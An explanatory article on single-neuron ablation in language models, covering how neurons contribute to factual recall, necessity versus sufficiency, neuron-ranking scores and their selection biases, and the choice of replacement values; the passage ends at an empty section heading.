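# Ablating single neurons to test whether a language model needs them to recall a fact

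## What a neuron is and what removing one can show

Single-neuron ablation is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. A researcher overrides the output of one neuron, a small unit inside a language model, while the model runs, and compares the model's answers with the ones it gave before. Suppose the model used to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" and now fails, while its answers about France and Japan stay the same. The researcher then has some reason to think that this neuron matters for recalling facts about Ireland. The strength of this evidence depends on what a neuron is, how the parts around it contribute to recall, and exactly what the researcher claims.

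### The model and its neurons

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, and each layer reads the vector at a token's position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. For the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ performs the update

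$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}_t^{\ell}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The other term comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, often called a feed-forward layer, which processes one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because every layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and we can study what happens when one is removed. Removing a contribution also changes the output of later layers, because their input includes what earlier layers added.

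Inside an MLP block sit thousands of hidden units, and these are the neurons. Neuron $j$ has read weights $k_j$ and a write vector $v_j$, both of which stay fixed once training ends. The block multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by the read weights to get a single number and passes that number through a simple non-linear function $f$. The result is the neuron's activation, $a_j$. Leaving out constant terms, the whole block computes

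$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = f(k_j \cdot x)$$

Ablating neuron $j$ means replacing $a_j$ with another number. Setting $a_j$ to zero removes the neuron's term from the sum and leaves the block's other terms unchanged.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared this formula in detail to a lookup table in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The read weights act as a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and the write vector is the value that the match retrieves. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students inspect the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. One responded to passages about television shows, another to fragments ending in "substitutes". An MLP block differs from a real lookup table in that it returns a blend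 of entries rather than a single one. A typical input gave non-zero activations to between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

In that model $f$ cuts off negative values, so a neuron either adds its write vector or adds nothing. Most current open models, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 among them, use a gated design with two sets of read weights, $g_j$ and $u_j$:

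$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x) \times (u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate reading is 4 and the second reading is 2, the activation is about 7.9; if the second reading is −2, it is about −7.9. So the same neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the sign of an activation is meaningful only in relation to the write vector. Because activations can be negative, zero lies somewhere in the middle of a gated neuron's range rather than at the bottom.

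### How "Dublin" comes out

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of factual recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on roughly 1,200 facts that the model could already complete. Their account describes how a model completes a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is".

At the position of "Ireland", early layers build up a representation of the subject. The researchers measured this by translating the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary items at each layer and counting how many of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Zeroing the MLP outputs across ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Information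 about the relation, here "capital", moves to the last position, the word "is". In the upper layers, attention at that position then extracts the requested attribute from the subject's representation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update had the eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by as much as 60%.

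A neuron can matter to this fact at different positions in the text. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for "knowledge neurons", which contribute strongly to one stated fact, at the position where the answer belongs. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked at the entity's name for "entity cells", which respond steadily to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Removing a neuron that matters at the name would probably impair recall of many facts about Ireland, while removing one that matters at the answer position would probably impair fewer.

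This account does not apply unchanged to every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that in the Qwen-based ones the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP blocks do. This is in slight tension with the findings on entity cells, which are MLP neurons and showed their clearest effects in a Qwen model. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the Qwen model that Choe and colleagues feature is much smaller. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found no single layer that retrieves a given fact in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. The subject usually had to pass through several layers, often non-adjacent, and for most facts a second set of layers could also retrieve the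 fact.

### Active, necessary, sufficient

Picking the neurons that are most active when a model states a fact is a poor way to find the neurons for that fact. Dai and colleagues tried it as a baseline on BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word. Setting about four neurons per fact chosen this way to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47% on average, while zeroing a similar number chosen by their estimated contribution to the answer lowered it by 29.03%. The baseline did poorly because its neurons were almost as active on other prompts, averaging 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on randomly sampled ones.

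A neuron that responds only to Ireland may still play no part in recalling its capital. Its write vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses for this question, or other neurons may cancel its effect. An earlier component may also drive both the neuron and the answer, so that the two are correlated without the neuron causing the answer. Observation alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers intervene.

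Researchers can test whether a neuron's signal is necessary or sufficient for recalling a fact. To test necessity, they start from a prompt that works, remove the neuron's normal signal, and check whether the answer "Dublin" disappears. To test sufficiency, they start from a prompt in which the signal is missing, such as one with a placeholder instead of "Ireland", then supply the signal and check whether "Dublin" appears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. For example, suppose the model answers "Dublin" whenever the total push towards that word reaches 10 units, and only the neurons listed here supply any.

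| Neurons carrying the signal | Remove one | Supply one alone | Each neuron is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, pushing 12 | 0 left: recall fails | 12: recall appears | necessary and sufficient |
| Two, pushing 6 each | 6 left: recall fails | 6: no recall | necessary, not sufficient |
| Two, pushing 12 each | 12 left: recall survives | 12: recall appears | sufficient, not necessary |
| Twenty, pushing 1 each | 19 left: recall survives | 1: no recall | neither |

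Two neurons pushing 6 each behave like an AND gate, because the answer needs both. Two pushing 12 each behave like an OR gate, because either is enough, and this is the simplest form of redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network that whether supplying a component's signal flips the answer depends on how much that signal differs between two prompts, and that whether removing it does so depends on how much the component carries on the current prompt. It also proves that neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions.

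I would not conclude much from a neuron failing both tests. Each of the twenty weak neurons fails them exactly as an unrelated neuron would, but together the twenty produce the answer.

A claim that a neuron is necessary should also specify the prompts tested and the replacement used for the neuron's activation, which reports often omit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an average effect over many prompts shows only what the intervention does on those prompts, whereas necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input and requires stating what stays fixed. The gap between the two is narrower here than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with and without the neuron. It is still an open question what should count as the neuron's absence.

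### Contributing, being needed, storing

Papers on the subject often conflate three claims. The first is that a neuron contributes to recall, meaning that its activation raises the chance of the right answer by some amount. This is true of every neuron in the table. The second is that recall needs the neuron, which is true only of the single neuron pushing 12 and the pair pushing 6 each. The third is that the fact is stored in the neuron. This is a claim about where the model's parameters hold the information, and removal alone cannot establish it. For example, a neuron might recognise the name "Ireland" and pass on a signal that later layers use to work out the capital, the currency and the languages. Ablating that neuron would stop the model from recalling any of those facts, though the neuron holds none of them.

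Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the same kind of experiment on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, removed transistors one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped just one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, but someone relying only on the experiment would conclude that they were specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, because a general-purpose part can look specialised when only three games are compared.

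Hochman and colleagues suspect something similar in language models. Researchers can often change a fact by editing a layer other than the one where their methods locate it. The proposed explanation is that an edit works by disrupting a step the computation requires, wherever the knowledge may be. Loose wording makes the confusion worse. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, partly because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to the field's young vocabulary rather than its findings.

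Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once, but it means that a feature need not line up with a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea in small artificial networks, also reports that neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several can occur in the same layer, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Removing one neuron may therefore damage things that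 nobody thought to test, and a fact spread over many neurons may survive the loss of any one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many of the features that researchers have since extracted as directions are substantially cleaner than single neurons, so the neuron may not be the natural unit to remove.

### Amnesia and grandmother cells

The term "amnesia" comes from neurology, where it means a loss of memory, often after brain damage, that can leave speech and reasoning largely intact. Yona and colleagues use "entity-specific amnesia" for a model that loses its recall of facts about one entity but still produces fluent text and answers questions about others.

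The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke. Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who treated the hero of *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encoded his mother. The patient still understood what a mother was, but had lost every association with his own. The surgeon then moved on to grandmothers. The story is a closer analogy to ablation in a language model than it first looks, because the surgeon removes the cells for one entity and the patient's intact concept of a mother serves as a control. Around the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski independently proposed "gnostic units", cells that respond to complex objects or categories.

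Whether brains contain such cells is still in dispute. Barwich counts the idea as a failure, more because nobody settled what it meant than because anyone disproved it. It was unclear whether the cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond only to the sight of her or also to her voice and smell. Roy (2020) rejects that verdict in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*. The most famous candidate was a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

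Applied to a language model, the analogy suggests a unit that responds selectively to one entity and whose loss selectively impairs recall about it. It does not imply that the unit is the only one for that entity, or that the memories are stored in it. Yona and colleagues describe their cells as points of access to circuits distributed elsewhere in the model, and they found reliable single-neuron effects for many entities but not all. Unlike Lettvin's patient, who permanently lost the concept of his mother, a model recovers everything as soon as the researcher stops overriding the activation.

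## How the neuron is chosen, and how the choice can bias the test

Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which Yona and colleagues found their clearest entity cells, has 530,432 neurons, 18,944 in each of its 28 layers. Ablating each neuron in turn would take more than half a million runs of the model for a single prompt. Researchers therefore first rank the neurons by a score that takes less compute, and ablate only the top one or the top few. The choice of score determines what kind of neuron they test and can inflate the effect they measure.

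### Ranking by estimated effect on the answer

Two common scores use gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. A neuron's gradient here is how fast the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes this gradient for every neuron.

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find their knowledge neurons. Let $\bar a$ be a neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets that activation to $a$. The score is

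$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar a\right)$$

The researcher raises the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the activation. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, the drop in the answer's probability when only this neuron is set to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of a zero ablation, though in practice it is probably less accurate than the formula suggests. Moving each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately would take more than six million gradient computations for nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds, so they presumably moved many neurons at once, which would make each score a share of the neurons' combined effect.

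A neuron may score highly on one prompt because of the prompt's grammar or vocabulary rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored each fact on several paraphrases, using an average of 8.63 templates per relation. For each paraphrase, they kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold on more than a set share of the paraphrases. They started that share at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The small final average, 4.13 neurons per fact, is therefore partly a result of the range they chose.

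The neurons left after filtering were fairly exclusive to individual facts. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The neurons chosen by the activation-only baseline were much less exclusive, with two facts with different relations sharing 1.92 on average.

The other score, activation times gradient, is cheaper. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used it on Llama-3.1-8B in this form:

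$$\left|\, a \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a} \,\right|$$

Here $\hat y$ is the token that the model ranks first, whether or not it is correct. The formula extends the slope at the neuron's normal activation in a straight line down to zero activation, which works if the true curve is nearly straight. Suppose instead that the answer's probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as the activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 0.9, and that the neuron's normal activation is 4. Ablating the neuron would lower the probability by 0.8. But the slope at 4 is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero and the neuron drops out of the ranking. Integrated gradients would average the slope over the whole path from 0 to 4. The slope averages 0.4 over the first half and is zero over the second, so the overall average is 0.2, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct 0.8.

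Because of the absolute value, neurons that work against the prediction can rank as high as those that support it. Neither score detects a neuron whose role another neuron can take over, even if the model needs at least one of the two.

The score also depends on what the neuron's activation is compared with. Both formulas compare it with zero. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead multiplied the slope by the difference between a neuron's activation on a prompt such as "The parents" and its activation on a matched prompt such as "The parent", which calls for a different verb. For the capital of Ireland, the matched prompt might ask about France. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however much the answer depends on it, so this version leaves out the processing that all questions about capitals share. They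 also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which substitutes linear steps for the model's non-linear ones while computing the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

### Ranking by response alone

Yona and colleagues ranked neurons without looking at any answer. They read each neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each reading with the neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 399 generic prompts, and computed a stability score across the prompts about the entity:

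$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + 10^{-6}}$$

A neuron scores high if its activation at the name is far from its usual level and nearly the same whatever question the prompt contains. The score squares the difference from the usual level, so a neuron can rank equally high whether the name consistently raises or lowers its activation. With only two prompts, dividing by the variation between them can give odd results.

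| Readings on two prompts | Squared mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.1 | 25.5 | 0.05 | about 510 |
| 12 and 10 | 121 | 1 | 121 |
| −12 and −10 | 121 | 1 | 121 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 |

The neuron with activations of 12 and 10 responds about twice as strongly as the one with 5.0 and 5.1, yet it scores less than a quarter as much, because the weaker neuron's activations happen to be close together. The last row shows the extreme case, where an exact tie leaves only the tiny constant in the denominator and a neuron that barely responds gets the highest score. Yona and colleagues used half-precision arithmetic, which rounds activations coarsely enough to make exact ties possible.

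Among half a million neurons, some will almost certainly give two nearly equal readings by chance. Suppose that no neuron had anything to do with the entity and that each gave two independent readings from a standard normal distribution. For about 600 neurons, the two readings would be within 0.002 of each other. In about 90 of these, the readings would average above 1 or below -1, and all 90 would score above 1,000. With 100 prompts instead of two, the problem disappears. The highest-scoring irrelevant neuron would score roughly 0.2, while a neuron whose readings average 11 with a standard deviation of 1 would still score 121.

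The number of prompts therefore matters a lot. Yona and colleagues say they used two prompts per entity for localisation, and call this a limitation, but they also list 100 templates as the full set used in their runs. Indirect evidence suggests that luck did not decide most of their rankings. When they repeated the search on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the same neuron came first for 190 of the 200 entities. A neuron that had narrowly come first by chance would be unlikely to stay first after further training.

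Another weakness of the score, which more prompts would not fix, is that it never compares one entity with another. Its baseline comes from generic prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", with the reading taken at the last token, here "in". A neuron that responds to many kinds of names can therefore look exceptional for any one of them. In the list of 200 entities, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers take the reading. A shared last word does not always lead to a shared neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. The search also found a single neuron for Paris across several scripts, so these neurons respond to more than spelling. Still, a neuron that ranks first for both Madrid and Atlético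 de Madrid is not specific to either.

The top neurons for 99% of the entities were in the first six layers. Yona and colleagues attribute this to the model, since their search covered all 28 layers, but the score may have contributed. In early layers, the vector at the name has taken in little from the words before it, so activations there vary less from prompt to prompt. Less variation makes the score's denominator smaller, which raises the score. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA the same score picked neurons that were more widely spread across layers and generally deeper.

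Neurons that respond strongly do, to some degree, have stronger effects. According to *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, neurons with outsized influence on the next token had peak standardised activations about 93% higher than average. But the weakness that Dai and colleagues found in their activation baseline also appears in a larger comparison. Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by eight different scores, assembled groups from each ranking, and counted the prompts on which at least one group passed their ablation tests. Activation times gradient covered 9.94% of prompts, and the gradient alone covered 6.31%. Scores that used only activations covered between 2.53% and 2.74%, slightly less than the 2.91% covered by groups whose members the researchers had shuffled at random. Standardised activation, which is used to calculate the stability score, covered the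 fewest prompts. This is not a direct test of the stability score, because Shilov and colleagues took their measurements at the position of the prediction instead of the name, and did not look for consistency across prompts about one entity.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The noise in these scores comes from the wording of the prompts rather than from measurement, since a model computes the same activations each time it processes the same prompt. A neuron may matter for "The capital of Ireland is" but hardly at all for "Ireland is governed from". Its score on a few prompts therefore reflects both its typical effect on recalling the fact and the particular wording of those prompts. Choosing the highest of many such scores tends to select a neuron whose score was inflated by that wording.

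Suppose that no neuron had any typical effect on a fact, and that prompt-specific effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The top neuron of 530,432 would still appear to lower the answer's probability by about 4.7 points on the prompt used to find it. Its expected effect on a new prompt would be zero. Averaging over nine prompts during the search would reduce the apparent effect to about 1.6 points. The bias is smaller, but still present, when some neurons have real effects. If prompt-specific effects account for half the variance in the scores, the top neuron's effect on new prompts will on average be about half of what was measured in the search.

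Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. For example, a researcher selects the brain regions that respond most strongly in a set of recordings, then uses the same recordings to show how strongly they respond. A related problem, multiple comparisons, is that some neurons pass by luck when many are tested. A threshold that an irrelevant neuron passes one time in 20 would let through about 26,500 of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, a researcher would need a threshold that an irrelevant neuron passes about once in ten million tries.

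Choosing a neuron by its measured effect can make it look more specific to the target fact than it is. The researcher picks a neuron because ablating it has a large effect on prompts about the target, then compares that effect with the damage to control prompts. This selection favors neurons whose effect on the target was overestimated by chance, but it tends not to inflate the damage to the controls. The target effect can therefore look larger even if the neuron matters equally for both.

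Rankings by effect are the most exposed to selection bias, because integrated gradients estimates the same quantity that the ablation then measures. The paraphrase filter used by Dai and colleagues helps, because a quirk of one wording will seldom recur in 70% of the others. They also checked their neurons' activations on web text not used in the search. The average activation was 0.485 on passages that expressed the fact and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only its subject. However, they do not describe using separate prompts for the suppression test, so selection bias may account for some of the 29% drop in the answer's probability.

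The stability score is cleaner in this respect because it doesn't use answers, and Yona and colleagues found their neurons with different templates from the questions they used to test them. But they later selected again, labelling 131 of the 200 neurons trustworthy based on the ablation results and other automated checks, including whether the neuron was in an early layer. They then tested sufficiency only on these neurons and reported the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, a way of picking the strength that they acknowledge can be optimistic. For a fair comparison, control neurons must also be tested at all nine strengths and reported at their best.

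The basic remedy is to find the neuron on one set of prompts and test it on another. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected neurons on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the damage on 200 different ones, with random sets of the same size for comparison. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts and tested on roughly ten million more. Their groups covered 10.31% of the prompts in the first set and 10.37% in the second, so the inflation is negligible at that scale. A researcher studying one fact has far fewer prompts. Nine paraphrases leave perhaps three for the test, and all of them contain the word "Ireland". If the neuron is supposedly used for an entity, holding back whole relations is more informative. For instance, the researcher could find the neuron on questions about age and origin and test it on questions about marriage.

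It also helps to run the search on invented names, because some neuron will rank first even for a person who doesn't exist. A researcher can put a few hundred such names through the same templates and record the top scores, which a real entity's neuron should clearly exceed. Invented names don't work for testing the ablation, because the model has no knowledge of them to lose. For that test, the researcher can ablate a neuron found for a different entity and count how many of these mismatched pairs pass the same checks. If 10 of 200 mismatched pairs pass, roughly 10 of the successes among the 200 matched pairs could be luck.

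### Different scores, different neurons

Even without bias, the result would depend on which score is used to choose the neuron. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a variant of integrated gradients on six tasks in five models. They did this first for components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and then for individual neurons. For components, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

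They measured the overlap between two selected sets as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in both sets combined. The overlap was 0.16 for neurons, which means two lists of 100 neurons would share about 28. For components it was 0.23, compared with 0.56 between the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore altered the selection of components more than changing the task did.

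The selected neurons also varied from one example to the next. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example of a task and looked for those that recurred in at least half of the examples. The recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Dai and colleagues could find recurring neurons more easily because they compared paraphrases of one fact, which have more in common than two different additions do. Still, ablating a task's recurring neurons damaged that task far more than ablating any other task's neurons did.

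Methods can agree much better when a mechanism is concentrated in a few neurons. Another team had used a more laborious method to trace addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the 14,336 neurons of that layer by activation times gradient, the top 40 included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, which use part of the same mechanism, the top 40 included 14 of 15. This variation in agreement matters most when an ablation has no effect. If recall survives the removal of the top-ranked neuron, the researcher has learned something about that neuron, but another score might have ranked a different one first.

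### Neurons or learned features

Researchers who prefer not to rank neurons usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern across many neurons. To ablate a feature, a researcher runs the activations through the autoencoder, sets the feature to zero, and puts the rebuilt activations back into the model.

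*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Gemma-2, using facts from the same collection as Dai and colleagues. In the 2-billion-parameter model, ablating the selected neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by 45%, while ablating features of the same MLP activations lowered it by 73%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the drops were 43% and 78%. Features were also easier to interpret. A language model's predictions of how strongly each feature would respond correlated with the true activations at 0.58 in the smaller model and 0.64 in the larger one, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 for neurons.

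Those gaps are large, but they reflect the selection method as well as the type of unit, because Chen and colleagues chose features by activation and located neurons with a separately published method. Their best result, a drop of about 85%, came from features of the residual stream after the MLP block. These features can carry whatever earlier layers and attention have written there, so removing one may take away far more than a neuron supplied. Activations rebuilt from features also differ slightly from the originals, and unless the researcher corrects for that error, it counts towards the measured damage.

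The main evidence for using neurons comes from 2026. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when everything else in the tested part of the model was held at its average. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, and ablating them almost eliminated the choice. Sets of autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute neurons' poor reputation to two choices in earlier work. The first was to compare features with the coordinates of the MLP block's summed output, which are not neurons in the sense used here. Using neuron activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. The second was to use integrated gradients, and replacing them with RelP closed the remaining gap. Neurons are also practical to test because they are already part of the model, so a researcher can remove one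 without relying on a second network, which would introduce its own errors.

A November 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues provides further support. According to Shilov and colleagues, it found sparse neuron-level computation in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Li and Subramani also present preliminary evidence that sets of features are no better than sets of neurons at being both consistent across examples and specific to a task.

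For factual recall, the evidence still favours features over neurons, since features did better in the direct comparison on facts and the strongest result for neurons concerns grammar. Arora and colleagues did find small sets of neurons that link a city to its state on the way to naming the state's capital, but a computation that can be described well using 200 neurons may not depend on any one of them. In the catalogue that Shilov and colleagues compiled, retrieval and computation together accounted for only 2.9% of the prompts that their classified groups covered. However, they examined only the final position of each prompt, so the catalogue would miss a neuron that acts earlier, at the entity's name.

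## What replaces the neuron's activation: zero, an average or a negative multiple

After choosing a neuron, researchers have to choose what number replaces its activation. They call all the common replacements ablation, but the replacements test different things, and using a negative multiple of the original activation removes no information.

### The common replacements

Write $a(x)$ for the neuron's normal activation on prompt $x$, and $v$ for the value that the researcher substitutes.

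| Method | Replacement | What the researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $v = 0$ | Whether the answer survives when the neuron writes nothing |
| Mean ablation | $v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i)$, over $n$ reference texts | Whether the answer depends on how the neuron's response here differs from its average |
| Resample ablation | $v = a(x')$, for another prompt $x'$ | Whether the answer survives when the neuron responds as it does to $x'$ |
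| Optimal ablation | $v = a^*$, the least damaging constant | How well the model can do when the neuron carries no information about the prompt |
| Negative scaling | $v = \alpha\, a(x)$, with $\alpha < 0$ | What happens when the neuron writes the opposite of its usual contribution |

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt. That prompt can be unrelated text or a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study, such as "France" in place of "Ireland". Many papers call the matched version counterfactual ablation or activation patching.

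Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the least damaging constant as

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_v(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_v(x)$ is its prediction with the neuron held at $v$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. The search for the constant uses gradient descent, but for a single neuron, trying a few hundred values would be enough. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Drawing values at random averages the damage over many constants, so it can't do less damage than the best of them.

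Minimizing the damage matters because a replacement can insert false information as well as delete information the model needed. Li and Janson call the insertion spoofing. The model then processes the prompt as if it concerned something else, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the neuron contributed. The optimal constant already deletes everything the neuron carried about the prompt, so any further damage from zeros, means or random values must come from spoofing.

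Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which write far more than a single neuron does, so spoofing may account for a much smaller share of the damage from zeroing one neuron.

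### Why zero is not a neutral value

Setting a neuron's activation to zero stops it from adding anything to the residual stream. But later layers were trained with the neuron's usual output, which need not be zero. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. The same split works for a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 on ordinary text and rises to 5 on prompts about Ireland. On those prompts, mean ablation lowers it to 3 and zero ablation lowers it to 0. On a prompt about France, where the activation stays at 3, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation still removes 3. If later layers rely on that constant 3, zero ablation will damage recall of facts about both countries, even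 though only the extra 2 is specific to Ireland.

Whether the constant part of the activation counts as something the neuron does depends on the question. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only character positions, which are the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Both results are correct, and the researchers conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

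Mean ablation can remove too little of a neuron's signal if the reference texts are too alike. Take a neuron whose activation is 10 on every prompt about Ireland and 0 on everything else. Its average over prompts about Ireland is 10, so replacing the activation with that average does nothing. An optimal constant fitted to the same prompts would also be 10. The average over equal numbers of prompts about 200 countries, including Ireland, is 0.05, so using that average removes almost the whole signal. The reference texts therefore have to vary in whatever the neuron is thought to indicate.

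Sometimes the choice of replacement value doesn't change the conclusion. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated residual stream coordinates that respond to grammar in seven models. Zeroing the most responsive 1% lowered accuracy on grammar tests by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. Replacing the selected coordinates with means instead of zeros also lowered accuracy more than doing the same to random ones.

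Zero and mean ablation give almost the same result when a neuron's average activation is close to zero, as an ideal entity cell's would be. If such a cell reaches 10 on one token in ten thousand and stays at 0 otherwise, its average is 0.001 and nearly every resampled value is 0, so the objection to using zero is weak. But the stability score that Yona and colleagues used is higher when a neuron's activation is further from its usual level, whatever that level is, so the neurons it selects may not usually be near zero. Reporting each neuron's average would show whether the choice between zero and the mean matters.

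### No replacement is always the gentlest

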